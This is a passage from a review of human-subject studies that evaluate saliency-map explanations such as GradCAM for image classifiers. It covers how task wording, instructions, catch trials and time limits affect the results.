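| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |

People estimated accuracy significantly better with GradCAM than with either of the other methods, though only by two or three points. On single photographs, GradCAM was significantly better than LIME but not than the third method. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly, so collecting only people's opinions would have missed GradCAM's small advantage.

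Part of GradCAM's advantage may come from how the maps were displayed. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photographs were faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. The team tried to compensate by placing the original photograph above every map.

The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it's unclear whether any of the maps helped. The standard ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs per class were typical, someone who marked every label as correct would have been wrong about 25% of the time, while participants who saw GradCAM heatmaps were wrong 37% of the time. Participants were still quite satisfied. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, warn that most explanations, whatever their quality, leave people more satisfied than no explanation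 does.

### Learning to predict a classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) included groups without heatmaps. Its 1,150 crowdworkers learned to predict a classifier's answers over three sessions. In each session, they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some people saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so they couldn't read the answer directly off a heatmap.

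The team ran three versions of the task. In the first, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The husky and fox versions used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so people couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

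| Task | Correct predictions, no heatmaps | Correct predictions, GradCAM | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaf families | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

The percentages are averages over the three sessions. GradCAM's gain for huskies and wolves was the largest of any method in the study and highly significant. Its gain for leaves wasn't significant, although three other methods helped there. No method made a significant difference for foxes.

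Colin and colleagues also showed one group maps highlighting the visually conspicuous parts of the photograph, regardless of the classifier. These people did about as well as those without maps, with ratios of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the husky result can't be due simply to people paying more attention when they have a map to look at.

Their explanation is that a heatmap shows where the classifier finds evidence, but not which features it uses there. People can guess the rule if the map highlights the snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the classifier uses the ears' shape, size or colour. Across the methods and tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, though three tasks are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

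The husky result matters for any comparison of classifiers. The heatmaps highlighted snow, which is implausible evidence for a wolf, so people would probably have rated them poorly. Yet people learned more about the classifier from these heatmaps than from those in either of the other tasks.

### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that heatmaps made people worse at identifying the wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. They showed 150 crowdworkers mislabelled photographs with the correct labels and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of each photograph: one from GradCAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output.

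In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed both problems, and workers still did worse with heatmaps (63%) than without (73%).

The drop was largest for mistakes between things that look alike (84% to 66%) and mistakes based on the surroundings (59% to 41%), such as "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. The second group had only 18 photographs. People did slightly, but not significantly, better with maps when the classifier's label was based on only part of the object or matched a different object in the photograph.

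Heatmaps of the background helped in the husky task because the classifier made the same kind of mistake again and again, and people could learn the rule from 15 examples. In Shen and Huang's study, heatmaps did harm when the surroundings had misled the classifier. Workers there had to explain one mistake at a time, and they couldn't tell from a heatmap spread over a bathroom which bathroom object the classifier had named.

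The answer options probably made the task easy even without maps. The four incorrect options were random ImageNet labels, so the classifier's label was often the only one that resembled the object or suited the scene. The five maps may have mainly distracted people from that clue. Since workers saw all the maps together, the experiments can't isolate GradCAM's effect.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

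A more practical use of heatmaps is to check a classifier's answers. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 laypeople, who saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. Half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs and the other half photographs of dog breeds.

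The team compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough. They weighted the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people with only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people with heatmaps scored six to eight points above the rule. On dogs, the rule scored 81.14% and beat people with and without heatmaps, for whom the paper gives a single figure of 76.45%.

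On dog breeds, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, whether they saw heatmaps or only its confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps hurt, but for GradCAM, the poor results without heatmaps suggest that the main problem was laypeople overruling the network on breeds they didn't know. When the researchers included adversarial photographs, GradCAM users were right about dogs 60.56% of the time and people without heatmaps 61.71%, which isn't a significant difference. People who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse, at 56.67%.

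GradCAM mainly seems to have made people a little more willing to accept labels. These figures are for ordinary photographs, half of them mislabelled:

| Photographs | Right decisions, confidence only | Right decisions, with GradCAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, label right | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet, label wrong | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Dogs, label right | 75.1% | 77.9% |
| Dogs, label wrong | 41.7% | 39.5% |

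The changes are small, but in both sets people accepted more correct labels and caught slightly fewer wrong ones. Most labels are right in practice, so the weighting by frequency raises the score of anyone who accepts more of them. This could explain much of GradCAM's benefit on ImageNet even if people learned nothing about the network.

A comparison with maps unrelated to the classifier also supports this reading. One group saw maps from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph. On ImageNet, including adversarial photographs, this group was right 72.06% of the time, compared with 72.58% with GradCAM and 72.44% with no map.

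Kim and colleagues found a stronger tendency to believe the classifier in *HIVE*'s agreement task. Fifty crowdworkers per study saw one prediction at a time with its GradCAM heatmap, but without the class name, and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones for birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% for ImageNet. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, their decisions were correct 52.6% of the time for birds and 57.8% for ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

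Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but people who know nothing about a prediction may just assume that a computer is usually right. The heatmaps gave people little help in rejecting wrong predictions. Because there was no group without heatmaps, we can't tell how much of people's belief in the predictions came from them.

The heatmaps themselves may be at fault, not only how people read them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human judges. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then added this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence. The detector never improved by more than 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, the relation between well-placed heat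 and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another. A doctor who trusted a diagnosis because the heat was in a sensible place would have gained almost nothing over reading the confidence score.

### Automatic scores as substitutes

Decision studies are slow and expensive, so researchers would like an automatic score that predicts the results. The most common candidates measure localisation, which is how well the heatmap matches the labelled object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often people made the right decision about each photograph. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

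Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the measure of human success was very noisy. Noise pushes correlations towards zero, so the true relation could be somewhat stronger. However, Kim and colleagues also found near-zero correlations between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction, so a heatmap that fit the object closely apparently didn't make people more confident.

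Kares and colleagues found a modest relation between how well heatmaps localised the object and how well people estimated accuracy. In the GradCAM group, the error in people's estimates fell by about 1.4 points for every extra 10% of the heat that lay inside the object's box. The relation was similar for Guided Backpropagation but wasn't significant for LIME. The comparison covered only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced it. Across the three methods, Guided Backpropagation had the best localisation score and GradCAM the worst, although people estimated accuracy best with GradCAM.

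Faithfulness scores haven't been better at predicting how much heatmaps help people. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion and found that, across their methods and tasks, more faithful maps were no more useful, and possibly less so. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, better Deletion scores were associated with better estimates by participants for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but the association was not significant for GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, but participants did not get their best results with it.

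Localisation scores seem to predict which heatmaps people prefer more reliably than which heatmaps help them make decisions. In Zunino and colleagues' preference study, the pointing game was an acceptable substitute for people's votes, but there is no comparable evidence that a localisation score can replace a decision study.

### Whether plausibility matters anyway

One reply to these disappointing results is that people can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility, because people need it to make sense of what they see. On this view, plausibility may be necessary but not sufficient, so a task may show no benefit for other reasons.

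The husky result counts against this argument if "plausible" means that the heat falls where a person would look, because those heatmaps helped people by showing heat on the snow instead of the animal. The argument is stronger if "plausible" means only that people can read the map, since a clear patch of heat on snow is easy to read. But then the argument gives no reason to prefer a classifier whose heat falls on the animal.

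*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that automatic plausibility scores penalise an accurate heatmap if the classifier works in an unexpected way. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) uses a thought experiment to separate plausibility from faithfulness. If someone replaces a system with one that decides differently but keeps the old explanation, the explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful.

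Plausibility might still matter for uses that these tasks don't measure, such as teaching. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 worse performance. Many studies reported more than one of these results. The benefits were most consistent when people had to detect a classifier's faults or learn to tell similar categories apart.

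In the second kind, people study examples with heatmaps and later classify new images on their own. A heatmap that highlights the feature separating two species should help a learner more than one that highlights the background, so heatmaps that an expert would judge plausible could be more useful here. The evidence for this is indirect, since the two studies that Müller cites show that heatmaps can help learners, but not that more plausible heatmaps help them more.

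Heatmaps could also be used to make people willing to work with a classifier. Averaged over *HIVE*'s studies of four explanation methods, participants wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate than one with explanations before they would choose it for a low-risk job, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. They evidently valued explanations, which a company might reasonably care about. But they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they had learned their scores. They may have valued explanations partly because they thought they understood more than they did.

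### Where the three kinds of study agree and clash

Preference, naming and decision studies sometimes agree. Adding GradCAM to Guided Backpropagation helped workers name objects, and people estimated accuracy slightly better with GradCAM than with Guided Backpropagation. Similar classes, such as species of gull or fox, also cause problems in both naming and decision studies.

The results of different tasks conflict most clearly when a classifier uses the wrong evidence. Suppose one classifier recognises wolves by their faces and another by the snow. People would almost certainly prefer the first classifier's heatmaps, and they would name the animal more easily from the regions those heatmaps highlight. But if the task were to predict the classifier's output, the second classifier's heatmaps might improve people's accuracy more, because they reveal a rule that people wouldn't have guessed.

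A larger gain in a decision study therefore means that people learned something useful from the classifier's heatmaps, not that the classifier has better evidence. To compare the two classifiers, a researcher would have to look at what people learned, for example by asking them to describe each classifier's rule, as Im and colleagues did.

Nobody seems to have run all three kinds of study on the same pair of classifiers. Merkle and colleagues came closest by running preference and naming experiments on the same pruned networks, but they didn't test whether the heatmaps helped people predict what those networks would do.

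## What participants are told and how they understand the question

Researchers can show people the same heatmaps and get different results by asking different questions. Most crowdworkers know little about classifiers, so they have to turn a phrase like "more reliable" into something they can check in the picture. The easiest thing to check is usually how well the highlighted area covers the object.

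### Five wordings

Four of the wordings in the table below come from preference studies. The fifth comes from *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, in which Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal activity down into separate visual features. They linked features for whole objects to features for parts, then asked 32 unpaid volunteers whether highlighted regions were valid parts of a named object.

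| Study | What people had to judge | What someone new to classifiers would probably do | Is this a judgment of coverage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Which classifier is more reliable | Pick the picture that looks more competent, which could mean sharper or better placed | Partly |
| Zunino and colleagues | Which highlight is a better explanation for the presence of the object | Pick the highlight that points to the object | Almost entirely |
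| Merkle and colleagues | Which algorithm is more reasonable | Consider whether the red areas would help a person recognise the object | Mostly, but useful surroundings may count |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Which heatmap is the clearest and most accurate explanation | Pick a neat heatmap that fits the object closely | Yes, along with neatness |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | Whether the region is a valid part of the object | Apply the definition in the instructions | Yes, by definition |

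The last two columns are inferred from the wordings. "Reliable" is the hardest word for workers to apply because reliability is about answers they never see, so things like sharpness can influence the rating. Few workers will take Zunino and colleagues' question literally when they see an airplane and two highlights. Under a literal reading, the best explanation for the presence of an airplane would be a runway.

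Merkle and colleagues chose "reasonable" because people in their initial tests understood it better than "explainable". That was a sensible choice, but "reasonable" may mean something different to participants than "explainable" does. They still report the answers as a measure of explainability.

Prabhakaran and colleagues told people in their question to avoid heatmaps whose regions were too broad to be informative. This instruction counts against GradCAM's blurred patches, so it may explain part of MorphoSHAP's large lead in preferences.

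Benou and Riklin Raviv defined the task in the most detail. For a car, their instructions listed the whole car, the tires, windshield, mirrors and several other parts as valid, and excluded irrelevant background. This definition suits a test of whether a feature is part of an object, but in a comparison of classifiers it would make all use of context an error.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence of what people actually do. Their workers rated how well each heatmap represented the photograph's label and explained their ratings in writing. Two of the researchers sorted these reasons and settled on five criteria:

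- whether the heat covered the named object
- whether it included particular parts of the object
- whether it strayed onto irrelevant objects
- whether it was too wide or too narrow
- whether it had the object's shape

All five are about how well the heat matches the object. One worker praised a heatmap because it "perfectly captures the shape of the ball". But the workers had just marked the important parts of each photograph themselves, which probably encouraged them to compare the heat with their own marks. The team had also picked photographs for which the sharp version's heatmap already fit the label, so workers had little opportunity to favor a heatmap for highlighting useful context.

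### A boat classifier that relies on water

Zunino and colleagues describe how a classifier could learn to recognise soccer balls by the grass around them, and a classifier could likewise learn to recognise boats by the water. Suppose a photograph shows a small fishing boat as a grey smudge far out on a foggy lake, and two classifiers both label it "boat". Classifier A uses the hull, so its heatmap covers the smudge. Classifier B uses the water, so its heatmap covers the lake around the smudge. Assume both heatmaps are accurate.

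If the question is "Where is the boat?", A wins easily.

If the question is "Which region explains the answer?", workers could choose B. The smudge alone might be a shed or a parked car, and the water makes it recognisable as a boat. But a worker who takes the question literally should call it a tie, because each heatmap correctly explains its own classifier's answer.

If workers are asked "Which classifier would you trust?", their answer depends on the job they have in mind. Someone who thinks of boats on trailers, or of empty lakes, will choose A. Someone who wants to sort holiday photographs into boats, cars and trains might choose B, since water is a good clue even when the boat is hard to make out. Zunino and colleagues accept that context helps when new photographs resemble the training ones. They guided their network only on some passes through the training photographs, partly because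 constant guidance would make it ignore context completely and perform worse.

Workers can also interpret the same question differently, which may make the result look like a weak preference. Suppose 100 workers are asked whether region A or region B explains a classifier's answer, "boat". Sixty look for the boat and choose A, while forty look for the best clue and choose B. The split suggests a mild preference for A, even if every worker was certain.

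Workers may have interpreted "reasonable" differently for one photograph in Merkle and colleagues' first experiment. Three workers found the 4-fold network's heatmap clearly more reasonable, and the other two clearly favored the unpruned network's. The team suggests that familiarity with the subject may play a role. Different interpretations of "reasonable" would produce the same split, and ratings on a five-point scale don't show which explanation is right.

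### When "best describes the object" becomes "trust"

Some papers report their results as trust, although participants judged something else. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people with no background in the field two heatmaps for each of 250 ImageNet photographs, one from GradCAM and one from their own variant. Participants knew the class and chose the map that best described the object. The variant scored 109.69 and GradCAM 56.08, which the paper presents as greater trust in the underlying model, but both heatmaps came from the same VGG-16, so people weren't comparing models. *SS-CAM* (2020) also reports its results as trust, although its ten participants chose the better visual explanation of the object from six kinds of map.

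In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020), ten participants saw GradCAM and LIME explanations for a classifier of LEGO pictures and chose the one that made them trust the system more. On average, 80% favoured GradCAM. The researchers hid the classifier's predictions so that right or wrong answers wouldn't influence the choice. But this meant participants couldn't know which answer an explanation was meant to support, so they had little to judge by except its appearance. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the label and using only photographs that both of their classifiers labelled correctly.

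### Giving examples or withholding them

Zunino and colleagues withheld examples because examples can influence workers. If the instructions present heat on an airplane as good, workers will mark down heat on the runway, and the study will partly measure how well they follow the researchers' definition of a good heatmap.

Workers who aren't told how to judge a heatmap make up their own standard. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some workers wanted the heatmap to cover the whole object, while one wrote that it "needs to only emphasize the critical area". Unless workers explain their answers, researchers can't know which standard each of them used.

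Withholding examples makes sense if the aim is to learn what untrained people find convincing, because their own definitions are part of what the study measures. If the aim is to compare the evidence two classifiers use, it's probably better to explain what a heatmap is without saying what a good one looks like. Researchers could tell participants that the red areas influenced the computer's answer most and may or may not be on the object. To illustrate this, they could show two examples from classes outside the study, one with heat on the object and one with heat on its surroundings, without calling either one good or bad.

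Kim and colleagues did something similar in *HIVE*, where workers saw example explanations for one correct and one incorrect prediction. The examples showed that a wrong prediction can come with an explanation too, but workers still believed most of the wrong predictions in the GradCAM studies.

### Telling people the correct class

In *HIVE*'s test with four heatmaps per photograph, workers normally didn't see the name of the correct class. ImageNet photographs can contain several objects, so Kim and colleagues worried that the task might be ambiguous. They reran the test on the same photographs with the correct label shown, for both GradCAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and so produces its own heatmaps.

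| Task | GradCAM, no label | GradCAM, label | BagNet, no label | BagNet, label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the correct class's heatmap, classifier right | 51.2% | 49.2% | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Pick the correct class's heatmap, classifier wrong | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| Pick the predicted class's heatmap, classifier right | 48.0% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Pick the predicted class's heatmap, classifier wrong | 35.6% | 33.2% | 34.0% | 32.8% |

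Accuracy was lower with the label in six of the eight comparisons, the same in one and higher in one. The largest drop was 4 points, but individual workers' scores varied so much that, with 50 people per group, chance would typically change each difference by about 4 to 6 points. So the evidence that the label hurt performance is weak, but surprisingly, it clearly didn't help much.

Kim and colleagues suggest that labels may lead people to favour heatmaps that localise the object well, though good localisation could be a poor guide in this task. That would fit their GradCAM results on ImageNet, where the runner-up's heatmap peaked on the object almost as often as the winner's. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether workers who saw the label chose better-localised heatmaps more often than those who didn't.

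If the suggestion is right, it affects most preference studies, because they usually name the object. In the boat example, the word "boat" would draw people's attention to the hull before they considered the water. Leaving out the label isn't a good solution, as the LEGO study shows. Researchers could instead present the label as the classifier's answer ("the computer answered 'boat'"), which might draw less attention to the object than "this is a boat" does.

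*HIVE*'s comparison comes close to an experiment that changes only what people are told. None of the studies behind the five wordings reports what happens when different people judge the same heatmaps under different wordings. Zhang and colleagues had workers rate the same heatmaps for both truthfulness and helpfulness, and the two networks ranked in the same order on both. But the same person answered both questions about each heatmap, which may have made the answers more alike. People's comments do distinguish the two ideas, as some found the heatmaps for sharp photographs unhelpful because they could already see the object.

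A researcher could test the effect of wording in almost any preference study by randomly giving half the workers a differently worded question. If workers preferred the same classifier's heatmaps under both wordings, the result would be much easier to believe.

### Tutorials, practice and quizzes

Kim and colleagues avoided technical terms in their instructions, writing "photo" instead of "image" and "previously-seen photos" instead of "training set". Workers saw a preview of the task and could reopen the description at any time.

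ProtoTree, one of the methods in *HIVE*, reaches an answer through a series of comparisons arranged as a decision tree, so workers needed more preparation. The team explained a small example tree and gave them two warm-up exercises. Workers couldn't judge ProtoTree's predictions significantly better than chance, but they had answered 86.5% of the questions about the example tree correctly, so the team could rule out confusion about decision trees as the explanation.

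Asking people whether they understand is much less informative, because *HIVE*'s participants rated their understanding almost as high before the task as after it.

Zhang and colleagues gave workers a one-page tutorial on image labelling, blurring, heatmaps and how to interpret the survey questions. Workers then had to pass a four-question quiz to continue. For two of the questions, they had to mark the relevant places in a photograph and in a heatmap.

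A quiz like this can also teach participants that a good heatmap marks the object, since they have to mark the object to pass. This hardly matters if the researchers want people to judge how well a heatmap covers the object, but it would put the boat classifier that relies on water at a disadvantage. A more neutral quiz would test only whether people can read a heatmap, for example by showing red on the water and asking which part of the photograph influenced the computer most.

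Practice trials carry the same risk if workers get feedback on which heatmap was "right". Practice trials without feedback still let workers see the range of heatmaps before their answers count, so they are less likely to change their standards halfway through.

### Hiding the classifier and mixing up the positions

People who know that one classifier is newer or more accurate may favour its heatmaps for that reason. Merkle and colleagues therefore didn't tell workers how heavily they had pruned each network. Zhang and colleagues labelled their heatmaps A, B and C and arranged them in random order.

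Even when the classifiers' names are hidden, if one produces coarser blobs than the other, a worker may start to recognise it after a few trials and keep voting for or against it out of habit. Using two classifiers with the same final grid size reduces this problem, and so does giving each worker fewer trials.

Random placement prevents a preference for one side of the screen from helping one classifier. Suppose 10% of workers always click on the left, and the rest have no preference between the classifiers. If classifier A's heatmap is always on the left, A gets 55% of the votes, a bigger lead than either of those Merkle and colleagues found with overlays in their pre-study. With random placement, A gets about 50%.

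Even with random placement, workers who always click left pull the overall result slightly toward an even split. If they make up 10% of workers and the other 90% prefer A by 60% to 40%, the overall result is 59% to 41%. If everyone who judges a photograph sees the same arrangement, the workers who always click left will also all vote for the same classifier on that photograph and seem to agree with each other. Randomizing the arrangement for every answer avoids this.

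### Whether to offer an "equal" answer

Zunino and colleagues made workers choose one of two heatmaps, while Selvaraju and colleagues and Merkle and colleagues let them say that the two were equal. Forcing a choice captures slight preferences, but it also makes workers with no preference pick a heatmap. If ten workers see no difference and choose at random, one heatmap will still get more votes on about three quarters of the photographs.

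An "equal" option can show whether workers see little difference between two heatmaps or disagree about which is better, which a forced choice would hide. In Merkle and colleagues' first experiment, workers compared heatmaps from a pruned network with those from the unpruned one. They chose "equally reasonable" less often when the pruned network was smaller, but overall they showed almost no preference for either network's heatmaps. They apparently noticed that the heatmaps differed more but didn't agree on which were better.

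The disadvantage of an "equal" option is that workers may choose it for different reasons. They may think both heatmaps look good or both look bad, see no difference, or not want to think about it. Researchers could offer "both make sense" and "neither makes sense" as separate answers, or follow an "equal" answer with a forced choice and report both answers. *SS-CAM* included a "Not sure" option for people who couldn't tell the maps apart, but this doesn't suit someone who sees the differences and finds the maps equally good.

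In the boat example, a worker who realises that each heatmap explains its own classifier's answer can say so only if the study offers an "equal" option. Otherwise, the worker has to judge the heatmaps by some other standard, most likely where the boat is.

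## How careless answers are found and what minimum times do to the results

A worker can understand the question and still answer it carelessly. A random click pays as much as a careful answer, and in a preference study the two are hard to tell apart afterwards because neither heatmap is the right answer. Researchers therefore try to keep careless workers out and to discard the answers of those who get in.

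Researchers usually combine several checks to find careless answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but no single method reliably solves the problem.

Two related studies describe their checks in unusual detail. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. Workers chose the copy that would activate one of a network's feature maps more strongly, and most of them also saw example images that activate that feature map. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar task to compare nine networks. Neither study used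 heatmaps, but both used forced choices on Mechanical Turk, so their checks also apply to heatmap studies.

### Approval rates

The easiest filter to apply is a minimum approval rate, which screens out workers before they see a trial. Merkle and colleagues required at least 90%, which is lenient for this literature. Zunino and colleagues required 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, and Zhang and colleagues required more than 97% and at least 5,000 tasks. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues required 99% and 2,000 approved tasks, and admitted only workers from six countries where they could be expected to know English.

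A near-perfect approval rate doesn't guarantee usable answers. Only 76,000 of the 133,310 trials in that study (57%) passed the later checks. Some of the rest came from workers who entered the study twice because of a technical fault, and others may have come from people who found the task too hard.

Researchers approve most of the work they receive, which makes a worker's approval rate less informative for the next study. Zunino and colleagues accepted and paid for everyone's work, so any careless worker in their study left with a slightly better record. Paying everyone is fair, and researchers can still exclude answers from the analysis. A worker may also be using someone else's record. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers on Facebook.

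### Quizzes and practice trials

A quiz catches people who haven't read or understood the instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' first study, 32 of 36 workers passed the screening, and in the second, 162 of 191 did. The team excluded seven more workers from the second study for mislabeling over 60% of the sharp photographs they saw. This rule is sensible for a study about blur because workers who can't identify what is in a sharp photograph can't say much about a heatmap on a blurred one.

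Practice trials can also screen out careless workers when the task has right answers. In the 2021 study, workers had to get all four trials in a practice block right and had at most five attempts. Someone who clicks at random passes a block one time in 16, so they have about a 28% chance of getting through in five attempts. The 2023 study allowed at most three attempts according to its appendix, but two according to its main text. A difference like that would change who gets in, so the exact rule is worth reporting.

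Quizzes and practice trials come at the start, when workers are freshest. They say little about the thirtieth heatmap.

### Catch trials

Catch trials continue to check for careless answers during the study. How well they work depends on how many there are and on the pass mark. The table shows the chance of passing for a worker who clicks at random and for a careful worker who gets each catch trial right 95% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the pass rules and aren't results from the studies.

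| Rule | Random clicker passes | Careful worker passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilgiç and colleagues: 1 of 1, three options | 33% | 95% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021: 2 of 3 | 50% | 99% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023: 4 of 5 | 19% | 98% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs: 8 of 10 | 5% | 99% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet: 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

Only about 28% of random clickers would have passed the practice blocks, and the 2021 rule would have caught half of those, leaving about 14%.

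Nguyen and colleagues' stricter rule for ImageNet excludes almost everyone who clicks at random, but it could also exclude many careful people for a single mistake. If careful workers got 99% of the catch trials right, 90% of them would pass, so the rule is reasonable only when the catch trials are extremely easy. The looser rule for dogs seems better.

Strict rules cause another problem in a study like theirs. The catch trials, like the real ones, asked whether the classifier's label was right. A high pass mark therefore selects for skill at the task as well as attention, and may raise the average accuracy of those who remain.

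Bilgiç and colleagues gave each participant 31 heatmaps, one of which was a catch trial, and 98% passed it. Someone clicking at random would fail it two thirds of the time, so the 2% failure rate suggests that about 3% of participants were clicking at random at that point. A single catch trial can't show whether participants were still paying attention ten heatmaps later.

Catch trials are hard to write for a preference study. One option is to pair a heatmap on the object with one in an empty corner. This works if the corner contains nothing relevant, but if the second heatmap covers the water around a boat, the trial will exclude people who think context is relevant. It is safer to ask a question with a factual answer, such as which object was in the last photograph or which of two heatmaps has more red.

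Researchers can also ask workers to explain their answers. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers whether heatmaps highlighted the main object, another object or the background. They required an explanation for each answer, rejected short or generic ones, and offered a bonus for detailed ones. This discouraged random clicking in 2021, but workers can now use a chatbot to write the explanations.

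### Always pressing the same side

Some workers click on the same side throughout. In the 2021 study, participants had to choose each side at least once. They also had to click a "Continue" button in the centre after every trial, so that the pointer didn't stay on the side they had just chosen. The 2023 study excluded anyone who chose the same position in more than 90% of trials.

With random placement, a careful worker will practically never choose the same side in more than 90% of 40 trials. But the limit should depend on the number of trials. Zunino and colleagues' tasks had ten trials each, and someone with no preference for a side will choose the same one at least nine times in about 2% of such tasks. Their workers completed roughly 1,320 tasks, so flagging those with at least nine choices of the same side would have flagged about 28 by chance alone.

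These rules only catch the laziest pattern. A worker who alternates between left and right will pass all of them.

### Minimum and maximum times

Researchers can set a time limit for the instructions, for a single trial or for the whole session.

| Study | Instructions | Single trial | Whole session or task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | At least 20 s | None given | 90 to 900 s |
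| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | At least 15 s | None given | 135 to 2,500 s |
| Zunino and colleagues | None given | None given | At most 600 s |

The 2021 study lowered its minimums to 15 seconds for the instructions and 40 seconds for the session when workers saw no example images, because there was less to look at. This is worth copying, since the same minimum would be stricter for workers who see one heatmap per trial than for workers who see two. The maximums are meant to catch people who interrupt the work, which the 2023 team assumed of anyone who took more than 2,500 seconds.

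A minimum time for the whole session doesn't stop workers from rushing through many of the trials. The 2023 session had at least 50 trials, counting practice and catch trials. After 15 seconds of instructions, a worker needed to average only 2.4 seconds per trial to reach the 135-second minimum. Someone could look carefully at the first 20 trials, click through the remaining 30 in half a second each, and still pass.

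A minimum trial time is a direct way to screen out careless answers. Quadri, Adorno Nieves and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification*, asked 70 workers which of two scatterplots had the clearer clusters, a forced choice much like one between two heatmaps. Their rule was to reject any answer given in under a second. They kept answers from 839 of the 840 trials for this question, and the other trial had no response, so the rule doesn't seem to have removed anything. The page also moved on by itself after ten seconds. This limit stops people from wandering off, but a visible clock may encourage them to hurry.

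A one-second minimum time is very lenient. It filters out people who click as soon as the page loads, but not workers who click at random every two seconds.

### Why an average time can't reveal rushing

Zunino and colleagues don't report a minimum time, but they do report that workers took an average of 137 seconds for a task of ten trials, or almost 14 seconds per pair of heatmaps. That average could still include many rushed answers. If workers rushed through 30% of the tasks in 20 seconds each, or two seconds per pair, and took just over three minutes for each of the rest, the average would still be 137 seconds. Since the limit was ten minutes, a few workers who left the page open while doing something else could have raised the average enough to hide even more rushing.

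Workers also had a reason to hurry. At $0.10 per task, someone who took the average time earned about $2.60 an hour, while someone who took 20 seconds earned $18. By comparison, the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues aimed for $15 an hour. None of this shows that workers rushed. To find out, a reader would need to know how many tasks took less than, say, 30 seconds. The median wouldn't be enough either, since it can stay the same however fast the fastest third of workers are.

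### What random clicking does to a preference

Suppose careful people prefer classifier A's heatmap with probability $p$, and a share $g$ of all answers are guesses that split evenly between A and B. The share of answers for A is then

$$q = (1-g)p + \frac{g}{2}$$

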